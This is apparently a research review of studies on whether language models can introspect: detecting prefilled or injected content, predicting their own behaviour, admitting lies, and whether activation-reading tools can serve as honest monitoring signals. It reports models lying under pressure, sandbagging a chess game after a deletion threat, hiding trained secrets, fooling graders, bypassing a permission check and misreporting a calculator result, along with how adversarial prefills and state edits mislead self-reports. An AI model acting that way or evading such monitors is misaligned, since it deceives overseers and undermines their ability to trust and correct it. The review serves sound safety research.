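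The model isn't entirely wrong to accept the word under injection, because the injection may have made "bread" the word it was going to say. In that case, "I meant it" would correctly describe the altered state, even though Lindsey wrote the word. Intention and authorship can also differ without injection. If someone prefilled "bread" after Lindsey's sentence "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", the word could easily match the model's plan, and comparing the two wouldn't show that the word was forced.

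### Swapping the question in the cache

G. and Lindsey changed the stored state of Llama-3.1-70B differently. They used the eight prompt pairs from their topic experiments, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The system prompt told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of prefilling, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

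The researchers then overwrote the cached keys and values for the user's question with those computed from the other prompt in the pair. The two prompts had the same number of tokens, so the entries lined up. The answer's text and the activations the model had computed while processing it could stay unchanged.

They always asked the open question and swapped in the cache of the specific one, but they varied who had begun the answer.

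| Answer to "Think of a food" | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after swapping in "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, for example about pizza | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Prefilled with "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The first row is a false alarm. G. and Lindsey produced one in each of the eight domains, though not always with the same timing. Swapping from the first generated token worked in only five domains. They could try several timings per domain, so eight out of eight probably overstates how reliable the method is.

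The second row covers the five domains in which a short prefill reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the swap, the model gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 for chemical elements.

The same cache entries made the model more likely to reject an answer about pizza and more likely to accept one about haggis, so the verdict depends on how well the answer fits what the cache contains. If the swap had only disrupted the model or biased it towards one verdict, both rows should have moved in the same direction.

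### Why a late swap works

The swap could change the verdict even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, as the model began its analysis with words like "Now let me". This is possible because the model reads the cached entries for both the question and the answer again at each token of the analysis.

The late swap changed the model's verdict, so the model must compare its answer with its plan when it is about to report on itself, or at least make a comparison then that can override any earlier result. If it had made the comparison only while reading the forced words, and stored the result at those positions, the swap would have left that result in place.

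Timing also distinguishes this check from the rise in entropy that follows an off-topic prefill. That rise occurs while the model writes the answer, and a later swap cannot undo it.

G. and Lindsey tested the separation more directly. At each layer, they computed what attention returned with the original cache and with the swapped one, and took the difference. They split this difference into a part along the directions they had found for surprise and entropy and a part at right angles to them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect of the swap. The effect therefore doesn't come from the surprise directions they had identified, although the model might represent surprise along other directions too.

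The late swap casts doubt on the reasons models give for their verdicts. In one of the paper's unpatched transcripts, Llama correctly reports a prefill in a reply about the colour blue, and explains that the first sentence seems "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The system prompt had suggested looking for changes of style. But swapping the question's cache doesn't change the answer's style, so style cannot be the only basis for such verdicts. Like the reasons Opus 4.1 gave for thinking of bread, the explanation may be one the model made up to suit its verdict.

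### A stored plan or a stored question

G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as carrying the model's intention, but the entries also carry the question. After the swap, the model's cache contains "Describe haggis" instead of "Think of a food". Even without a stored plan, the model could detect that an answer about pizza doesn't fit this question and infer that someone had interfered, as a person shown the wrong question would.

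The swap therefore shows that the verdict depends on what the cache holds about the question, but not whether the cache holds a plan or just the question's words. Swapping only the upper layers' entries could help distinguish the two, because the lower layers' entries, which stay closer to the words, would be left in place. Another test would be to ask the model to repeat the question after the swap, much as Lindsey had Claude copy the sentence. If it still repeated "Think of a food" but judged its answer against haggis, a stored plan would be the better explanation.

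### Whether injection only biases the answer

Lindsey's experiment avoids that problem because it adds a single concept and leaves the question in place. But researchers disagree about whether concept injection, the method it uses, can show that a model inspects its own state. Most of the dispute concerns a different test from the same paper, in which Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Across 100 trials without injection, the production models Lindsey tested never reported one.

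An injected vector might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got the opposite result with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far an injection shifted the model from "no" towards "yes". The strongest injection in the first layer caused a shift of 3.19 logits when they asked about an injected thought, and 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. In this model, the apparent ability to detect injections was entirely a bias towards "yes". Even with a shift of 3.19, the answer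 would usually have stayed "no", because the model initially favoured "no" by 3.96 logits.

However, a bias towards "yes" can't help a model identify which of ten sentences contains an injection. Hahami and colleagues found that the same small model could do this with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. It could also identify which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy (50% by chance). Both abilities were limited to injections in early layers. The model may simply pay more attention to a disturbed sentence, which would make it more likely to give that sentence's number.

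*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which investigates the mechanism behind detection in Gemma 3 27B, provides the best reply to the bias objection. If detection came from a single "yes" direction, then for two concepts A and B, at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger it. But both vectors triggered detection for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected easily.

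The researchers also traced how an injection changes the model's answer. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many weak features just above the injected layer, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the features that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect.

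This mechanism appears to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one, with a false alarm rate of 42.3%. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation. So both sides may be right about the models they tested.

The bias objection has little force against Lindsey's prefill experiment. A general bias towards answering "yes, I meant it" should appear whichever concept Lindsey injects, but the effect depended on the injected concept matching the forced word.

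### Detecting something without knowing what

A model might detect that its state is unusual without access to what the state contains. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Its 4,733 wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, and 74.8% of them were "apple".

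Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt barely affected how often the Qwen model reported an injection. But when the injection was in the later layers, stopping it there made the model mention the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is odd, and that continued steering then pushes it towards talking about the concept.

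Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that such reports can easily be wrong. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, 29% of the steered Qwen model's coherent responses said that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the real question was higher than either, so they still think the model detects something.

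Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell a change in their activations from something odd in the prompt (*Can LLMs Introspect?*). They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When they could also answer "the prompt was manipulated", neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. Gemma 3 27B failed this test too, so the gates found in that model may well respond to anything unusual.

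These findings weaken the claim that models recognise injected thoughts, but a detector that ignores content can't explain the prefill result. Injecting "bread" makes Claude accept the prefilled word "bread" as intended, and injecting another concept does not have the same effect, so the comparison must depend on content. Detecting injected thoughts and checking prefills also depend on different layers in Opus 4.1, which suggests separate mechanisms.

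Singh and colleagues also argue that genuine introspection requires a representation about the model's own state, and that a simple rule can produce accurate reports without one. This objection does apply to the prefill result, because a circuit that matches the word in the reply against a word stored earlier would behave just as Claude did, without representing anything as "my intention". Lindsey proposes a similar mechanism, with attention heads whose query represents the output and whose key represents the expected output, and acknowledges having no direct evidence of a representation about the model's own state. The objection matters less for finding out what a model would have said, because even a simple match would use the stored state.

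### Detection that the answer leaves out

In some models, a detection signal appears in the middle or later layers but disappears before the output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it filled the cache for the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the steering and, in a second turn, asked the model about an injection, so it could detect the steering only through the cache.

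By default, an injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to the intermediate layers, they found that an injection made "yes" much more likely starting at about layer 48 of 64. Its probability approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states raised the final probability after an injection to 39.9%, with a false alarm rate of only 0.8%.

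The cache also held information about which concept had been injected. When the model had to choose from a list of nine, its late layers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17. Readings from those layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "bread" or "cats". These results need not contradict the view that detection ignores content, because, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, the concept can persist in the cache without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their readings of the concept were most accurate with a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance.

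Refusal training may help suppress the answer. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction linked to refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The effect of prompting also varies between models, since the document that helped the Qwen model reduced accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no trace of interference.

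### A verdict that depends on stored state

Each of the two prefill experiments addresses a limitation of the other. Lindsey's injection was already in place when Claude read the forced word, so it may have made "bread" less surprising, and the later verdict may have relied on that lower surprise. G. and Lindsey's late swap rules this out for Llama, because it left the activations at the answer unchanged. However, their swap replaced everything the cache held about the question, while Lindsey's injection added only one concept.

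Together, these results are good evidence that a state stored before an output influences whether the model later claims that output as its own. The state could be anything from an interpretation of the question to a final choice of word. Combining the results assumes that Claude and Llama make the check in a similar way. A single experiment could avoid this assumption by adding a concept to the question's cached entries after the model has read the forced word.

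The model's verdict on whether an output was its own depends on stored state, so someone who can edit that state can make the verdict wrong in either direction. Lindsey got Claude to accept words as its own that it would normally have rejected, and G. and Lindsey got Llama to reject answers it had written.

Models often claim prefilled text as intended without any editing of their activations. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares what models do without a prefill to what they claim after one. For 85.2% of the prompts tested, Qwen3-32B refused without a prefill but claimed a prefilled, compliant answer as intended. The prefill could not have altered the activations at the prompt, so any disposition to refuse that the model had computed there was still in the cache. Either the model did not use it when judging the answer, or the forced text outweighed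 it.

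## How accurate models are about their own outputs

Besides asking models whether they intended an output, researchers have asked them whether they wrote a text, what they would say in a hypothetical case, and whether they have just lied. Models often answer these questions more accurately than chance, but much of their accuracy comes from information an outsider could also use, such as writing style.

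### Recognising inserted text

Wang and colleagues got stable answers from Claude Opus 4.5 to 652 of their 1,527 preference questions, and enough stable answers from seven other models to test them too. They inserted arguments for the option that each model normally rejects. They then asked each model who had written its earlier content and required it to answer "me" or "not me" immediately.

Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the insertions in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, and 9% of the fabricated turns. It never disowned a reply that it had really written. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two success rates:

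½ × (inserted text detected + own text accepted) = ½ × (0.35 + 1.00) ≈ 0.68

A model that always answers "me" scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, so 0.68 is better than guessing. In this test, Opus was always right when it answered "not me", but it also answered "me" for about two in three insertions, so that answer was weak evidence that the text was its own. Four of the eight models detected almost none of the insertions.

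How well models detect changes to their outputs depends heavily on how they are asked. With the strongest prompting, Opus detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. When it could think before answering, its balanced accuracy there reached 96%, which is possible only if false alarms stay below about 8%, so it was not simply reporting insertions more often. A question that didn't mention prefilling gave worse results than the standard one. When Wang and colleagues only asked 14 models to continue conversations in which one turn had been replaced, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies.

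### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Opus resisted 48.6% of the insertions in its reasoning, meaning that its final answer moved away from the inserted position. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After a fabricated turn, Opus resisted the insertion without detecting it in 28% of cases and detected it without resisting in 4%. When the insertion was at the start of its answer, Opus resisted without detecting it in 12% of cases and detected it without resisting in 28%.

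To find out what each model responds to, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. Another model's wording multiplied the odds that Opus would detect an insertion by 4.7, and an argument against Opus's preference multiplied them by 1.7. If Opus would otherwise detect 20% of insertions, another model's wording would raise that to about 54%, and an opposing argument would raise it to about 30%. The other two Claude models also responded mainly to wording, but Gemini 3 Flash responded to preference and not to wording.

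In all eight models, resistance to a prefill depended on whether it opposed the model's preference. Opus's odds of resisting were 32 times higher when the prefill opposed its preference, and foreign wording made almost no difference. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because resisting text that argues for the model's usual choice means abandoning that choice. Questions on which Opus was less consistent provide better evidence. The more consistently it chose an option without a prefill, the more often it returned to that option after one, while its rate of detecting prefills stayed about the same.

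When a model resists an insertion, the output it would have given reappears after the forcing stops. On questions about ethics and the model's own values, Opus resisted 86.8% of the insertions in its reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell to 52.7%. It tended to treat the inserted answer as its own mistake. After a fabricated turn in which it called waking a niece for school immoral, Opus reversed the verdict and said that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

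Wang and colleagues also made insertions that imitated five of Opus's own replies. Detection fell from 34% to 6% in the reasoning, from 35% to 0% at the start of the answer, and from 9% to 0% in earlier turns. The inserted text still argued for an option that Opus had rejected in all seven paraphrases, so Opus should still have detected the conflict if it had been comparing the text with its own choice. The cache-swapping experiments showed that Llama's verdicts can depend on a stored state, but Opus seems to rely mostly on style when it has to answer at once.

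### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

In longer transcripts, models use other clues to judge authorship, such as whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues had models fix software bugs and then asked them who had written the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, whichever model had done it. When Gemini was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the repair as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

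Formatting can also reveal that a message was inserted. The testing software had left tags in some of GPT-5.2's messages. The tested model could see them, but people reading the transcript could not. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. On one set of chat transcripts, it attributed 34% to another source with the tags present and 10% without them. On the bug-fixing transcripts, where the samples were smaller, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

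Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all the bug-fixing transcripts, including most of its own successful ones, so a test using only inserted text would have made it look excellent at detection. Its balanced accuracy was 54.3% with the original question. This rose to 86.3% when the question explained prefilling and listed signs to look for, which suggests that Opus 4.6 could often tell its own text from inserted text even though it answered "not me" by default.

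When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected insertions in its reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited structural oddities, mostly the visible tag that opened the reasoning section. But the paper's examples of untampered replies contain the same tag, and Opus rarely flagged such replies as not its own, so the tag alone can't explain its judgments.

Models are even worse at recognizing their own text when it comes without a surrounding conversation. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked each of ten models whether it had written various short essays and stories, a tenth of which were its own. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% of the time, as expected from guessing.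 At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

This contrasts with G. and Lindsey's finding that five post-trained models each had their lowest entropy on their own answers. The studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is loose, but a model's predictions can evidently differ between its own text and other text without the model correctly identifying which it wrote.

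### Predicting an answer without giving it

Researchers can ask a model directly what it would output in a hypothetical case. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) quoted a prompt and asked the model about a property of the reply it would give, such as the reply's second character, whether the reply would be an even number or whether it would favour wealth. They asked about a property because the model could produce the reply itself just by answering the quoted prompt. The model had to respond without reasoning first.

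Without extra training, models predicted their own outputs about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained other models on the same examples. If the examples were the only source of knowledge about a model, another capable model trained on them should have predicted its behaviour just as well.

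| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More training did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

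Another experiment tested whether the models had only memorised facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

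Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its reply by simulating the reply internally. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then identify the second letter, "u". Long replies don't fit into a single step of computation, which would explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. Yet Dong and colleagues' probes could forecast reply length from activations in other models, so a forecast may be present even when the model can't report it.

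A model also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon its own answer when challenged. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

A model's advantage in predicting its own outputs may not require it to inspect its internal states. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation gives a model access that an outsider lacks, but simulation doesn't meet their requirement that a model represent its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another objection, that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. Either way, a simulated reply is evidence about the real one.

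### Later tests of self-prediction

Evidence since then is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict themselves without special training. The tasks included predicting a given word of their reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not been given examples of the behaviour they were predicting, so this test is easier to pass than Binder and colleagues' comparison.

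*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that others can predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanations of its answers than from explanations by models from other families. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no advantage for two small models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test and reports the most negative results. It compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. The models predicted rates, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates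 where it misbehaves more.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When shown the exact questions, models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The last column has an advantage because averaging several answers removes noise. But a single model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

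On the capability test, models differed so little in which subjects were hard for them that there was almost nothing specific to each model to predict. On tests of agents following company policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, but self-prediction was still weak. In these tests, though, the models were shown only the opening of a long interaction, which may have made their behaviour hard for any predictor to forecast.

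From a description alone, models consistently predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. The difference was 15 percentage points. Frontier models were not clearly better than small ones at predicting their own behaviour, although the margin of error does not rule out a modest advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar argue that their results differ from Binder and colleagues' because a model can compute its answer to one prompt in a single pass, but no single pass contains a rate across many prompts. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can teach it such a rate, and in their experiments this improved the kind of predictions they trained. But the training also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the model was partly describing what it used to do.

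This distinction also limits what a model's self-reports can tell us when its output is forced. The model might be able to predict what it would have said to a particular prompt, at least if the answer is short, but its account of how it generally behaves mostly describes AI assistants in general.

### Asking a model whether it lied

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows is false. To find lies, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally and then again under pressure, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They treated conflicting answers as a possible lie, which GPT-5 then checked against the full record. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in twelve settings. In one, a model playing a family's publicist denies a conviction that it would otherwise confirm. In another, a model picks a worse chess move after reading that it will be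 deleted if it plays too well.

Gemma 3 models were trained to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but on the new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. Training on one kind of feigned inability carried over to the chess setting, which also involves feigned inability, so the trained models seem to have learned to recognize particular scenarios.

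Larger models needed no training, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 from prompting alone. Many of the lies are visible in the transcript, and some of the system prompts told the model to lie, so these scores don't show that it remembered lying.

Models of every size did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and a question about somebody else doesn't require it to. But the prompts differed in other ways. The simplest self-report allowed only a single letter, while the third-person version let the model explain its answer and give a score from 1 to 100. Changing only "you" to "the assistant" would be a cleaner test.

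Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure on new types of lie:

- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** In one setting, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it from the content of the question. If the process that writes the justification has no access to the influence of the star, the model isn't hiding anything, and training can't teach it to report a cause that it can't detect.
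- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** An unsure model may agree with a user because the framing tips its answer, with no plan to mislead. GPT-5's check changed 46% of the labels in a setting where models favour statements presented as their own.
- **Pressure may change what the model believes.** A model playing a publicist may hold the publicist's beliefs, in which case its statement conflicts with its neutral answer but isn't a lie. The shift in Gemma's factuality readings during roleplay fits this explanation.

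Under each of these explanations, the labels wouldn't consistently track lying, but a detector could still score well by recognising the setting. The explanations suit different settings, and none fits the chess case well, because the threat is plainly visible and the model has an obvious reason to play badly. A simpler possibility is that a model trained on a few distinctive scenarios learns shortcuts, as classifiers often do. Hopkins and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activations to decide between these explanations.

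Other studies also have this problem with labels. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or just learned the phrase. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One such model reasons that the user is female, chooses feminine endings in a French translation, and then denies having any information about the user's gender, which it clearly has.

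If a model is withholding information, training it to be more forthcoming could work where training a lie classifier did not. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives. Such training would not help with the starred answers if the model has no access to the reason for its choice.

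## Whether activation readings can serve as honest signals

Models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate, and a deceptive model could make them inaccurate on purpose. Activations may be a better source because a model does not produce them for anyone to read. To be an honest signal of what a model would say or do, an activation reading has to meet three conditions:

- It tells an observer more than the transcript does.
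- It stays accurate in situations unlike those that researchers built it on.
- The model cannot easily change it while behaving the same way.

Activation readings matter more now because models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems with no written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved ones that would take the student about 6 minutes.

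### Tools that describe activations

A probe can detect only a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Three other tools give more open-ended descriptions.

A sparse autoencoder, which McKenzie and colleagues used to find concepts for steering, splits an activation into features. A person or another language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. The reading for a token lists its most active features and their labels.

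An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the method that Anthropic describes, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions. Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as whether a text is positive, and then ask it new ones. But the oracle may infer an answer that the original model did not. For example, if the activations encode several clues that a user is Irish but not the conclusion, the oracle might draw that conclusion itself.

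A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question to guide it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

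L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always returning the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. They first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, so that the verbalizer would write readable prose. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

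This training rewards reconstruction, whether or not the NLA's claims are true. The NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not lower that rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA got the theme right but named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, and put more weight on claims that recur across several tokens.

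### Comparing the tools with a reader of the transcript

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, tests whether these tools help predict what a model will do. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find their causes.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names were evidently the cause.

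The pipeline has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. Opus tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses to each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
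4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and weak investigations drop out.

The researchers turn some of these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of a change can reach 13 points, so this gap keeps most labels from being wrong by chance. The false claims are still plausible, because Opus had judged those edits worth trying.

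Another model, the predictor, then receives the transcript, the behaviour, its original frequency and the proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also use one of the three tools up to five times, choosing which part of the transcript to examine. It cannot alter the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

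| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool beat reading the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call did not help Opus. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for the unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims. The researchers later filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not reproduce.

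The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it answered, although that reasoning could be misleading. When the model was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Why the descriptions did not help

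The predictor made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended a model that cannot generate text for a chatbot. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma's activations represented this limitation, and Opus correctly predicted that a reminder that chatbots must reply in natural language would make no difference.

In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. When given only the transcript, Opus had noticed where the name came from.

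The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were normally visible in the transcript. The NLA descriptions that Opus read stated a causal link between the two for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Weaker hints of a link were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

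The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on true claims and raised it from 74% to 81% on false claims.

CHIVE leaves open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. An activation records the state of one run, but predicting the effect of a prompt edit requires knowing how that state depends on the prompt. Predicting what a model would have said without a prefill is a similar problem, although CHIVE edits prompts rather than partly written replies.

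### Simple behaviours and claims about belief

In a summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Anthropic also uses these tools in its safety reports to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Models may represent such behaviour more distinctly, making it easier to read. Still, the tools failed on causes that are easy to check, which is some reason to doubt them when nobody can check the cause.

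Safety reports also tend to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. A tool could identify such a belief correctly even if it can't predict the effect of an edit. But many of these claims imply a counterfactual. A finding that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

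What an activation reading shows also depends on when it is taken. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the calculator had returned it. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

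Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see NLAs mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other methods. *Would this change your answer?* questions how much NLAs add even for generating hypotheses. It described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and both models named the cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

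Narrower readings could still bring gains. Sarfati's probe for file overwrites did better than a model that read the agent's reasoning, although that model saw only part of the transcript.

The early evidence on open-weight NLAs is discouraging for hard problems solved without written reasoning. When models had to answer competition maths problems immediately, the NLAs' descriptions of their activations sometimes contained a plausible method or an intermediate value, but rarely a coherent solution. Even those hints could have been guesses based on the problem and its likely answer.

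### Finding what a model was trained to hide

The same kinds of tools have done better in audits of models that researchers trained to hide something. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model gives clues to a secret word but never says it. An activation oracle, trained before the model learned the secret, reads the activations at the word "Assistant" and answers "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal its secret.

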